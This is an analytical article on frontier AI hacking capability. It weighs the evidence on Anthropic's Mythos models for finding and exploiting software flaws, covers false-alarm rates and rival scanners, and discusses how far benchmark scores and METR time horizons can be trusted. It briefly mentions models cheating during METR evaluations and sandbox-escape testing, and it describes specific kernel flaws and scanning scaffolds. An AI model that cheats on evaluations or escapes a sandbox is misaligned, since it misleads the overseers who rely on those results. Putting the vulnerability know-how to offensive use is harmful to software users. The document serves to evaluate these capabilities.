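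The more serious limitation is that the simulated networks had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has been given network access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Another outside tester, whose results are in the system card, reported that the model could not find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

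The Institute also estimates time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. How much better is unclear, because the test suite was too easy to find Mythos Preview's limit. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time.

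### How large the leap was

Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. Scores had risen in a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released in April, had the score that the trend predicted for about November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

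Epoch AI thinks some people who saw no difference between the two models were looking at the older version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The gap was wide on harder tests. In ExploitBench's standard set-up, for example, Mythos Preview became able to run its own code by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so with any of them.

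The choice of benchmark also explains much of the disagreement with Cal Newport, who saw only incremental progress. Newport compared scores on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The difference is 16.5 percentage points, but Mythos Preview also failed about half as often. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. CyberGym also gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger it, so it doesn't test whether the model can find flaws unaided or build a complete exploit.

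For discovery, the evidence of a leap is much weaker. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organisations made public. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This looks like the effect of a far better model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, the programme through which its partners use Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of flaws that an organisation finds depends on how hard it looks as well as on how good its tools are:

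flaws found = amount spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 average. An organisation could achieve the same increase without a better model by spending 3.6 times as much, if it kept finding flaws at the same rate per dollar. It would probably have to spend even more, because that rate usually falls as the easy flaws run out. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to separate the effect of higher spending from that of a better model. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

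The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a more controlled comparison by the security company XBOW. On a fixed set of tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Mythos Preview did less well on questions of judgement, such as whether a command was safe to run.

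### False alarms and inflated severity

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in April that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* also quotes her as saying that the restricted release "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". The blog flyingpenguin noted that the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

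The false-positive rate matters because someone has to check every report. A tool that finds 100 real flaws and raises 10 false alarms is very useful, but one that finds the same 100 flaws and raises 10,000 false alarms may be worse than having no tool.

The closest figure to such a rate in the announcement was about severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This does not show how many of the model's reports described real flaws. Suppose reviewers receive 100 reports, discard 30 because they describe no real flaw, and agree with the model's rating on 62 of the other 70. Agreement is then 89%, although 30% of the reports were false. Anthropic did not say whether its reviewers had discarded any reports before arriving at the 198.

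Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rests on those 198 reviews. Anthropic sent reviewers the reports that looked most severe, so the result may not apply to the rest. This is a bigger problem than the size of the sample, because if Anthropic had picked 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%.

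Khlaaf's complaint about false positives was slightly too strong even in April. Carlini and colleagues stated that all 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 reported were real, and that they had found no false positives in FFmpeg. Both statements concern memory errors, which a tool can confirm automatically. There was no false-positive figure for other kinds of flaw, such as a login check that an attacker can bypass.

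In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave an overall rate for the first time. Of 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, so 9.4% were false. They confirmed only 62.4% as both real and high or critical, so the model's severity ratings were considerably less accurate in this larger sample than the 89% had suggested.

The people who maintain the software rate the flaws lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Garrity reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, counting only flaws that both had rated. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own code, but they also know best which parts of it an attacker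 can reach.

By 2 November the false-positive rate had fallen to 5.8%. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for Mythos Preview and its other models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the severe ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings also include previously reported flaws and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without independent review, sometimes at their own request, so the 5.8% doesn't apply to those reports.

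Garrity doubts the confirmation rate because the ledger then listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, 247 against 202. That inference is weak, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and refiles them. Garrity's complaint about the bookkeeping is better founded, because the dashboard at the time listed 421 flaws as fixed by maintainers, more than twice the ledger's 202. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

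Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings. As of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to the dashboard text in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found it "weird" that so few had led to a fix, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic had already addressed the low number of fixes in its May update, saying that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had yet to pass, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down.

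The 90-day period no longer explains much of the low number of fixes. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about two in five of those reports. Duplicates among the early reports would raise that share somewhat. The low number doesn't show that the reported flaws aren't real, because many maintainers are volunteers with limited time. But it does mean the evidence for most of the findings is still the word of Anthropic and the firms it hired.

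The other half of Khlaaf's objection, about existing tools, still stands. Developers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and check for crashes. FFmpeg had been fuzzed extensively, so its 16-year-old flaw shows that Mythos Preview can find flaws that fuzzers miss. Such examples don't show how many flaws a fuzzer would find that the model misses, or which of them finds more for the same money. Answering that would require running both on the same code with the same budget, but Anthropic's evaluations compare AI models with each other.

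### The models that followed

Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and their results separate the two skills even more clearly. The company now uses a smaller version of its crash test, with about 830 entry points where a crash is known to be possible. The table combines figures from the Mythos 5.1 system card with earlier ones that Epoch AI reports:

| Model | Entry points where it caused a crash | Entry points where it gained complete control | Firefox exploits in 250 attempts |
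|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | Not given | 181 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

Exploit development has kept improving, while the crash rate has hardly changed since Mythos Preview. That could mean progress in discovery has slowed, or that the remaining fifth of the entry points are unusually hard and the test has nearly reached its ceiling. The Firefox test is now close to its own ceiling, so it no longer does much to distinguish between the best models.

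These figures describe the models with their safeguards off. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1. On most of Anthropic's services, requests that its filters flag as hacking go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

The Opus 5 row is the most informative, because the model finds crashes as often as the Mythos models but is much worse at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says this is deliberate and that it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive hacking tasks. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack either, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If both statements are right, some difference between the models other than such training must explain part of why Opus 5 exploits fewer flaws.

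## Whether other models could find the same software flaws

Shortly after the Mythos Preview announcement in April 2026, three security companies tested whether widely available models could find flaws that Anthropic had described. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, reported that all eight of the small or cheap models he tried could find one of them. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that none of five models found either of two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". But Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found both in every run. All three companies sell tools for this kind of work. They gave the models very different amounts of help, which explains most of the disagreement.

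### Three tests of the same two flaws

Two operating system flaws appeared in all the tests. The one in FreeBSD is an ordinary buffer overflow. FreeBSD copies the credentials in a network request into a 128-byte block of memory. A header fills 32 bytes, which leaves 96, but the credentials can be up to 400 bytes long and the code doesn't check their length. An attacker can therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of memory beyond the block.

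The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which combines a missing range check with an arithmetic overflow, is harder to see. The code compares two positions in a data stream by subtracting one from the other, and the overflow gives the result the wrong sign if they are about two billion apart. A full explanation also includes the null pointer that the system then tries to use, which crashes it.

Fort gave each model only the function that contained the flaw. The prompt added background, such as that the credentials come from the network, and often included a hint, such as to consider wraparound. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and it also proposed essentially the same fix OpenBSD's developers had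 adopted. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly but called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

Semgrep's researchers gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the function, with eight trials per model. Their tables are more favourable to the models than their summary is. When Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the FreeBSD function, they identified the overflow in every trial. None got the top score, which required more detail, such as the 304-byte figure. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave all three parts of the explanation in one trial and two parts in the other seven. GPT-5.4 gave two parts in six trials and one part in two, while Gemini missed the flaw every time.

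Opus 4.6 missed the wraparound in seven of eight trials, and GPT-5.4 missed it in all eight. AISLE's hint about wraparound therefore supplied the hardest step.

Vidoc Security started with the whole file but had the model divide it into portions. A separate copy of the model then examined each portion and could open other files to check its guesses. Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

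| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, eight models | The function, background and hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully explained it |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | The whole file | 7 of 8 trials, after a wrong first answer | 0 of 8 trials |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | The function alone | 8 of 8 trials | Three parts in 1 trial, two parts in 7 |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | The whole file, which the model divided | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |

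### Why Opus 4.6 scored both 0 of 8 and 3 of 3

For a scan to help a developer, three things have to go right. With each probability assuming the ones before it,

P(useful report) = P(model examines the flawed code) × P(it recognises the flaw) × P(the report survives checking)

Fort's test set the first probability to 1 and measured the second, while Semgrep's whole-file test measured the first two together. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 named a function other than the flawed one as the problem in all eight trials, but it explained most of the flaw every time it was given the right function.

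Vidoc's method removes that obstacle, because one copy of the model always examines the flawed function. The FreeBSD file had 42 portions, and the flawed function was the 30th. The model's task resembled Semgrep's easier test, except that nobody had told it which function mattered. Semgrep also asked for "the vulnerability" in its prompt, which invites one main answer per file, whereas each of Vidoc's 42 copies could report something.

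The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the two studies, Opus 4.6 succeeded on OpenBSD in three of the eleven whole-file runs. If the method made no difference, the probability that all three successes would fall among Vidoc's three runs is 1 in 165.

Dividing the file may not be the whole explanation, though. Opus 4.6 gave all three parts in only one of Semgrep's eight function-only trials. At that rate, all three answers would be complete in about one of every 512 sets of three trials. Access to the other files may have helped. Vidoc may also have scored more generously, since it counted a run as exact if the model reached the same core flaw or an equivalent root cause.

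Both models got only partway when Vidoc tried the method on flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In wolfSSL, the closest run found the right place and noticed a missing check, but it was the wrong one, so the model misjudged what an attacker could do.

### The cost of false alarms

A model that examines every function has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Vidoc Security doesn't say how many false alarms its method produced. Fort measured them for one function after a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. He gave six models the flawed and repaired versions, each three times. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version and in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. The most common argument was that the length of the credentials could be negative and so pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the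 length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative.

Suppose that 10 functions in a program of 10,000 are flawed, and that these rates apply to all of them. The model flags all 10 flawed functions and two-thirds of the other 9,990, which makes 6,660 false alarms. Only one alarm in 667 is real. The table shows how low the false-alarm rate has to be before the list is useful, assuming the model still catches all ten flaws:

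| False-alarm rate per sound function | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

These results are only illustrative because the sample is tiny and comes from a single function, and a freshly repaired function probably looks more suspicious than most code. Fort acknowledges that the prompt may also have pushed the models towards reporting a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in its three runs, but a model that wrongly flagged the repaired code 63% of the time would still raise none in three runs about 5% of the time.

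Fort also tested models on code that looks dangerous but is safe. A short program puts three items in a list: the word "safe", some text from the user, and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first item and then sends the second remaining item, "moresafe", to a database, so the user's text never reaches the database. GPT-OSS-20b correctly judged the code safe, but many larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, tracked the list incorrectly and reported a serious flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on the OpenBSD flaw, also got it wrong.

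### Filtering the alarms

AISLE next built a simple scanner to test whether cheap models could find real flaws across a whole codebase without being told where to look. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that the model first writes a short briefing on each file, then looks for flaws. To filter out false alarms, it reviews its findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. AISLE ran the scanner with six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, three times each. The scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18.

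Three of these models had also taken the earlier test. Their false alarms on repaired code fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, but their detections of the real flaw also fell, from nine in nine to six in nine. The task was harder this time because the file has 1,653 lines, but one would also expect some of the loss from a filter, since it will reject some true findings along with the false ones.

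The 1-in-18 figure also excludes false alarms about anything else in the file. When AISLE scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings remained after filtering. Fort used stronger AI tools to review the 30 or 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs that nobody had fixed. API fees for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, and all the tests came to under $100 in total. Fort does not claim that the scanner found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

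clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent trial of the same scanner, shows how much noise remains. The tester ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B, a model that fits on a single consumer graphics card. Thirty findings passed the filter. The tester checked all of them against the source code and found one real defect, which was not the flaw that AISLE's scanner had found. Gemma had examined the right function but had imagined a length check that the code doesn't contain.

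A single run was misleading. Gemma missed the overflow at first, but found it every time when clearbluejar repeated the scan of that file 17 times. GPT-OSS-20b also missed it at first, because its three reviews disagreed and the scanner dropped the finding. The finding survived 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

clearbluejar then added one more step, in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a place where an attacker could supply data. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In a separate check, the new step kept the real FreeBSD flaw five times out of five. A developer would still have to check the remaining findings by hand, but the list is much shorter, and the model is the same.

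### Scans of curl

Tests on known flaws can't show how many unknown ones a system will find. The data-transfer tool curl offers some evidence because its maintainers decide which reports are real. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he never got direct access to Mythos. Someone else ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl already documents, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

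Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl, though Stenberg noted that those tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Later releases show that many flaws remained when Mythos found so few. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek. The next release fixed ten more, and daniel.haxx.se's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22 for October, including one of high severity.

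AISLE (2026) found six of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in June. One had been in curl since March 2001, so it was in the code that Mythos scanned in May, but Mythos missed it. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more". Within days, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), AISLE had sent 29 reports, from which curl's team had confirmed six more vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

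This is good evidence that Mythos is not uniquely able to find flaws. It is weaker evidence about which underlying model is better, because the scans may have differed greatly in cost and number of attempts. AISLE had also been working on curl since autumn 2025 and knew the code well.

Public credits for other projects support the same conclusion, with the same weakness. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic over the same period. In the April release of the encryption library OpenSSL, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, and AISLE had reported that one 63 days earlier. Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, but he does not claim that it does at writing exploits.

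Anthropic was reporting more flaws in curl by November, when its scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified real flaws, but only five of those flaws counted as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had decided to raise its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

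### The Firefox fixes

Mythos seemed far more successful in Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with typically 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423 for the Firefox 150 release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity.

Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of these 111 also came from Mythos but went into other releases. Another third came from other models in the same scaffold, and the rest from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos therefore accounts for roughly 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73%, and other models in Mozilla's scaffold for about 37. The 37 can't be compared directly with the 308 because Mozilla doesn't say how much scanning it did with each model.

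Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of running them. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced too many false alarms to be practical. It solved much of that problem with a scaffold in which the model writes and runs a test to show that a bug is real. Mozilla's developers first used this scaffold with Opus 4.6 and found many unknown flaws. They then expanded it to many machines and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. Separating the effect of the new model from that of the larger operation would require running Opus 4.6 in the April version of the scaffold on the same code with the same budget, and Mozilla has published no such comparison.

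The Firefox and curl totals also count different things. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error, and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit it. Curl's team rejects many real errors because they are unlikely to harm anyone. Firefox is also a much larger program. Mozilla's engineers had spent months adapting their system to it, while curl's result in May came from a single initial scan.

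### A benchmark on which Mythos missed most flaws

Counts of fixed bugs show how many flaws a system found but not how many it missed. A test can measure both if people have already identified the flaws in the code. Two numbers then describe the result:

precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws in the code

In August 2026, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reported results for one kind of flaw, in which a website lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. The test used four programs with 144 such flaws. Mythos found 20 of them, and its recall of 13.9% ranked 15th among 17 configurations.

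| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2 beat Mythos on both measures. But Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models in the table ran with a standard prompt. Semgrep also used a language model to score Mythos and a fixed matching rule to score the others. The result shows that a buyer of Anthropic's product should not expect it to find most flaws of this kind, but not how Mythos would do under the same conditions as the other models.

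The type of flaw may also matter, since a model that is good at finding memory errors won't necessarily be good at finding access-control flaws. A crash can confirm a memory error, but a website that shows one customer another's invoice keeps working normally, so to spot the flaw, the model has to understand who is supposed to see what.

### Whether the model or the scaffold does the work

Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". Fort compares finding flaws to looking for lost keys in a huge building, where a hundred competent people can check every room, so nobody needs a genius to guess the right one. The comparison explains how dividing up the code helped Opus 4.6, but it holds only if the searchers recognise the keys. Most of Fort's eight models couldn't explain the OpenBSD flaw even when they were shown the flawed code and given a hint.

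In the better-controlled comparisons, both the model and the scaffold had large effects. Opus 4.6 went from no successes on OpenBSD to three out of three when the scaffold divided the file. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold brought the score back to zero. In Semgrep's August test, one model's recall varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, one of them Semgrep's own product. With the same prompt, recall varied 5.7-fold among the models in the table other than Mythos. A weak model in a good scaffold may therefore beat a strong one in a poor scaffold, and a comparison that changes both at once can't show which mattered.

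These results undercut any claim that only a restricted model can find ordinary kinds of software flaws. They don't make the ability less real, and if cheap models can do much of the work, more people have access to it, including attackers. The results also provide little evidence about exploit development, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest.

Even if a small, cheap model can find a flaw, finding it may take more than pattern matching. Concluding otherwise would mean assuming that small models can only match patterns, which none of these experiments tested. A model's size affects what it costs to run, but we can't tell from its size how it reached an answer. The scaffold's contribution doesn't show that the model is only matching patterns either, because a scaffold can put the right function in front of a model, but the model still has to work out what is wrong with it.

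The results on individual flaws give some evidence for each side. The FreeBSD flaw is a standard example of unsafe copying, so a model could flag it by recognising the type, and most of the models that also flagged the repaired version may have done this. GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart in all six runs, although they differ only in the added length check. It also worked out the consequences of wraparound in OpenBSD once the prompt had mentioned it, but it couldn't follow three items through a list. Together, these results look more like a collection of partial rules than a general procedure for analysing programs. Researchers have found such collections in models doing arithmetic, and some work well beyond the simplest cases.

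## What an evaluation score does and does not show

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. In August, Mythos came 15th of 17 in Semgrep's test of access-control flaws. Both results can be right, because each concerns specific tasks under specific conditions. But people usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model is good at hacking, and inferring that from a score requires several assumptions.

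### Four steps from a score to a claim

Suppose a model solves 90% of 200 competition problems and its developer announces that it can do mathematics as well as a graduate student. The announcement assumes that:

1. The problems represent the ability, so a model without the ability would fail them.
2. The answers were not in the training data.
3. The developer tested the model under stated conditions, such as a number of attempts and a computing budget, and the claim is about a model running under those conditions.
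4. Success on the test carries over to real mathematical work.

Psychology has a large literature on the first assumption. A construct is a quantity, such as a personality trait or mathematical reasoning, that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models and lists several things to check, including face validity and content validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a sensible test of the ability, and content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the ability.

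Other checks compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. Their scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities than to each other, which is called discriminant validity. If mathematics scores rose and fell exactly in step with scores on a history quiz, the mathematics tests might be measuring something much broader, such as model size.

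The two sides of the dispute attack and defend different steps:

| Step | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The items represent the ability | Models can pass by shortcuts, as o3 did on some visual puzzles | Scores have risen on many different tests |
| The answers were not in the training data | Questions leak, and new ones resemble old ones | Models also prove open theorems and find unknown flaws |
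| The conditions fit the claim | The scaffold or a large number of attempts did much of the work | Users can run the same set-up |
| The result carries over to real work | Real work is messier and often has no checker | Maintainers have fixed hundreds of flaws that models found |

The next-token prediction account concerns the first two steps. Someone who disputes the other two may have no view on how models work. Melanie Mitchell objects to the first step. She told Quanta Magazine that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and she wants them to adapt methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

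Some results need fewer of these steps. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is itself mathematical work, so nobody has to argue that it represents such work or carries over to it. But one such success doesn't show how often the model will succeed on other problems.

### Best-case and dependable performance

A model that succeeds on 90% of its attempts can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on what its users need. If it makes five independent attempts,

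P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%

P(five successes out of five) = 0.9⁵ = 59%

Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k measures how often it succeeds in all k. Pass@k is the right measure for a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one success. A company that lets a model pay its invoices without supervision should look at pass^k, because it needs every attempt to succeed.

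Attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed tasks. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 66% of the tasks at least once and 34% all five times. If every attempt were a coin flip, those figures would be 97% and 3%. A success is therefore more likely to be repeatable than the average success rate suggests, but users usually can't tell in advance which kind of task they have.

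The gap between best-case and dependable performance is large on longer tasks too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, looks at 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time and four (21%) reliably. One could truthfully report either percentage as the share of day-long tasks it can do.

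*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how dependably models answer easy questions. Its benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

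Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the best-case measure, which credits a model for succeeding at least once, all five scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap was much wider for some cheaper models. One scored 18.6% for consistency but at least 98.5% on the best-case measure.

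A score can fall from 97% to 86% without a hidden defect that shows up only when questions are repeated. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these questions than on text and symbols. A model that miscounts mugs may have failed to detect one, so most of the errors are weak evidence about whether models reason well once they have the facts.

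The 86% also does not measure how dependable models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. The best models would presumably do better on easy questions picked at random.

Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known benchmark of expert questions. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When they released it in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. "The low scores were the point", according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Because of this selection, o1's score did not mean that it knew 8% of what experts know. Later improvement on such a benchmark is more informative than the first score, provided that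 developers haven't trained on the questions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores are better at ranking models than at showing how far apart they are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay from August 2026, argues that a small increase in a benchmark score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. If so, a graph of scores can't show whether progress is speeding up.

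METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours. It is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. On tasks it completes, it is typically several times faster than a person.

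To calculate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt. A model then attempts each task about six times in a scaffold, and a program scores the results. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, they fit a curve for each model:

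log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, since each doubling of t lowers the left side by β. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is

t = 2^(α/β)

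The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. The table uses an invented but plausible β of 0.6 for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The 27-hour figure would badly mislead someone who needs 99% reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would be very hard to measure. It would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. For example, if a mistake in the instructions made one task in fifty impossible, no model could reach 99% on the set. METR chose the 50% threshold because it can be measured well, and does not suggest that 50% reliability is good enough for real use. It also publishes 80% horizons, which have followed a very similar trend, so it expects horizons at higher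 levels to do the same.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed them because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

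### Objections to the time horizon

The human times are less exact than the curve suggests. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in these times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

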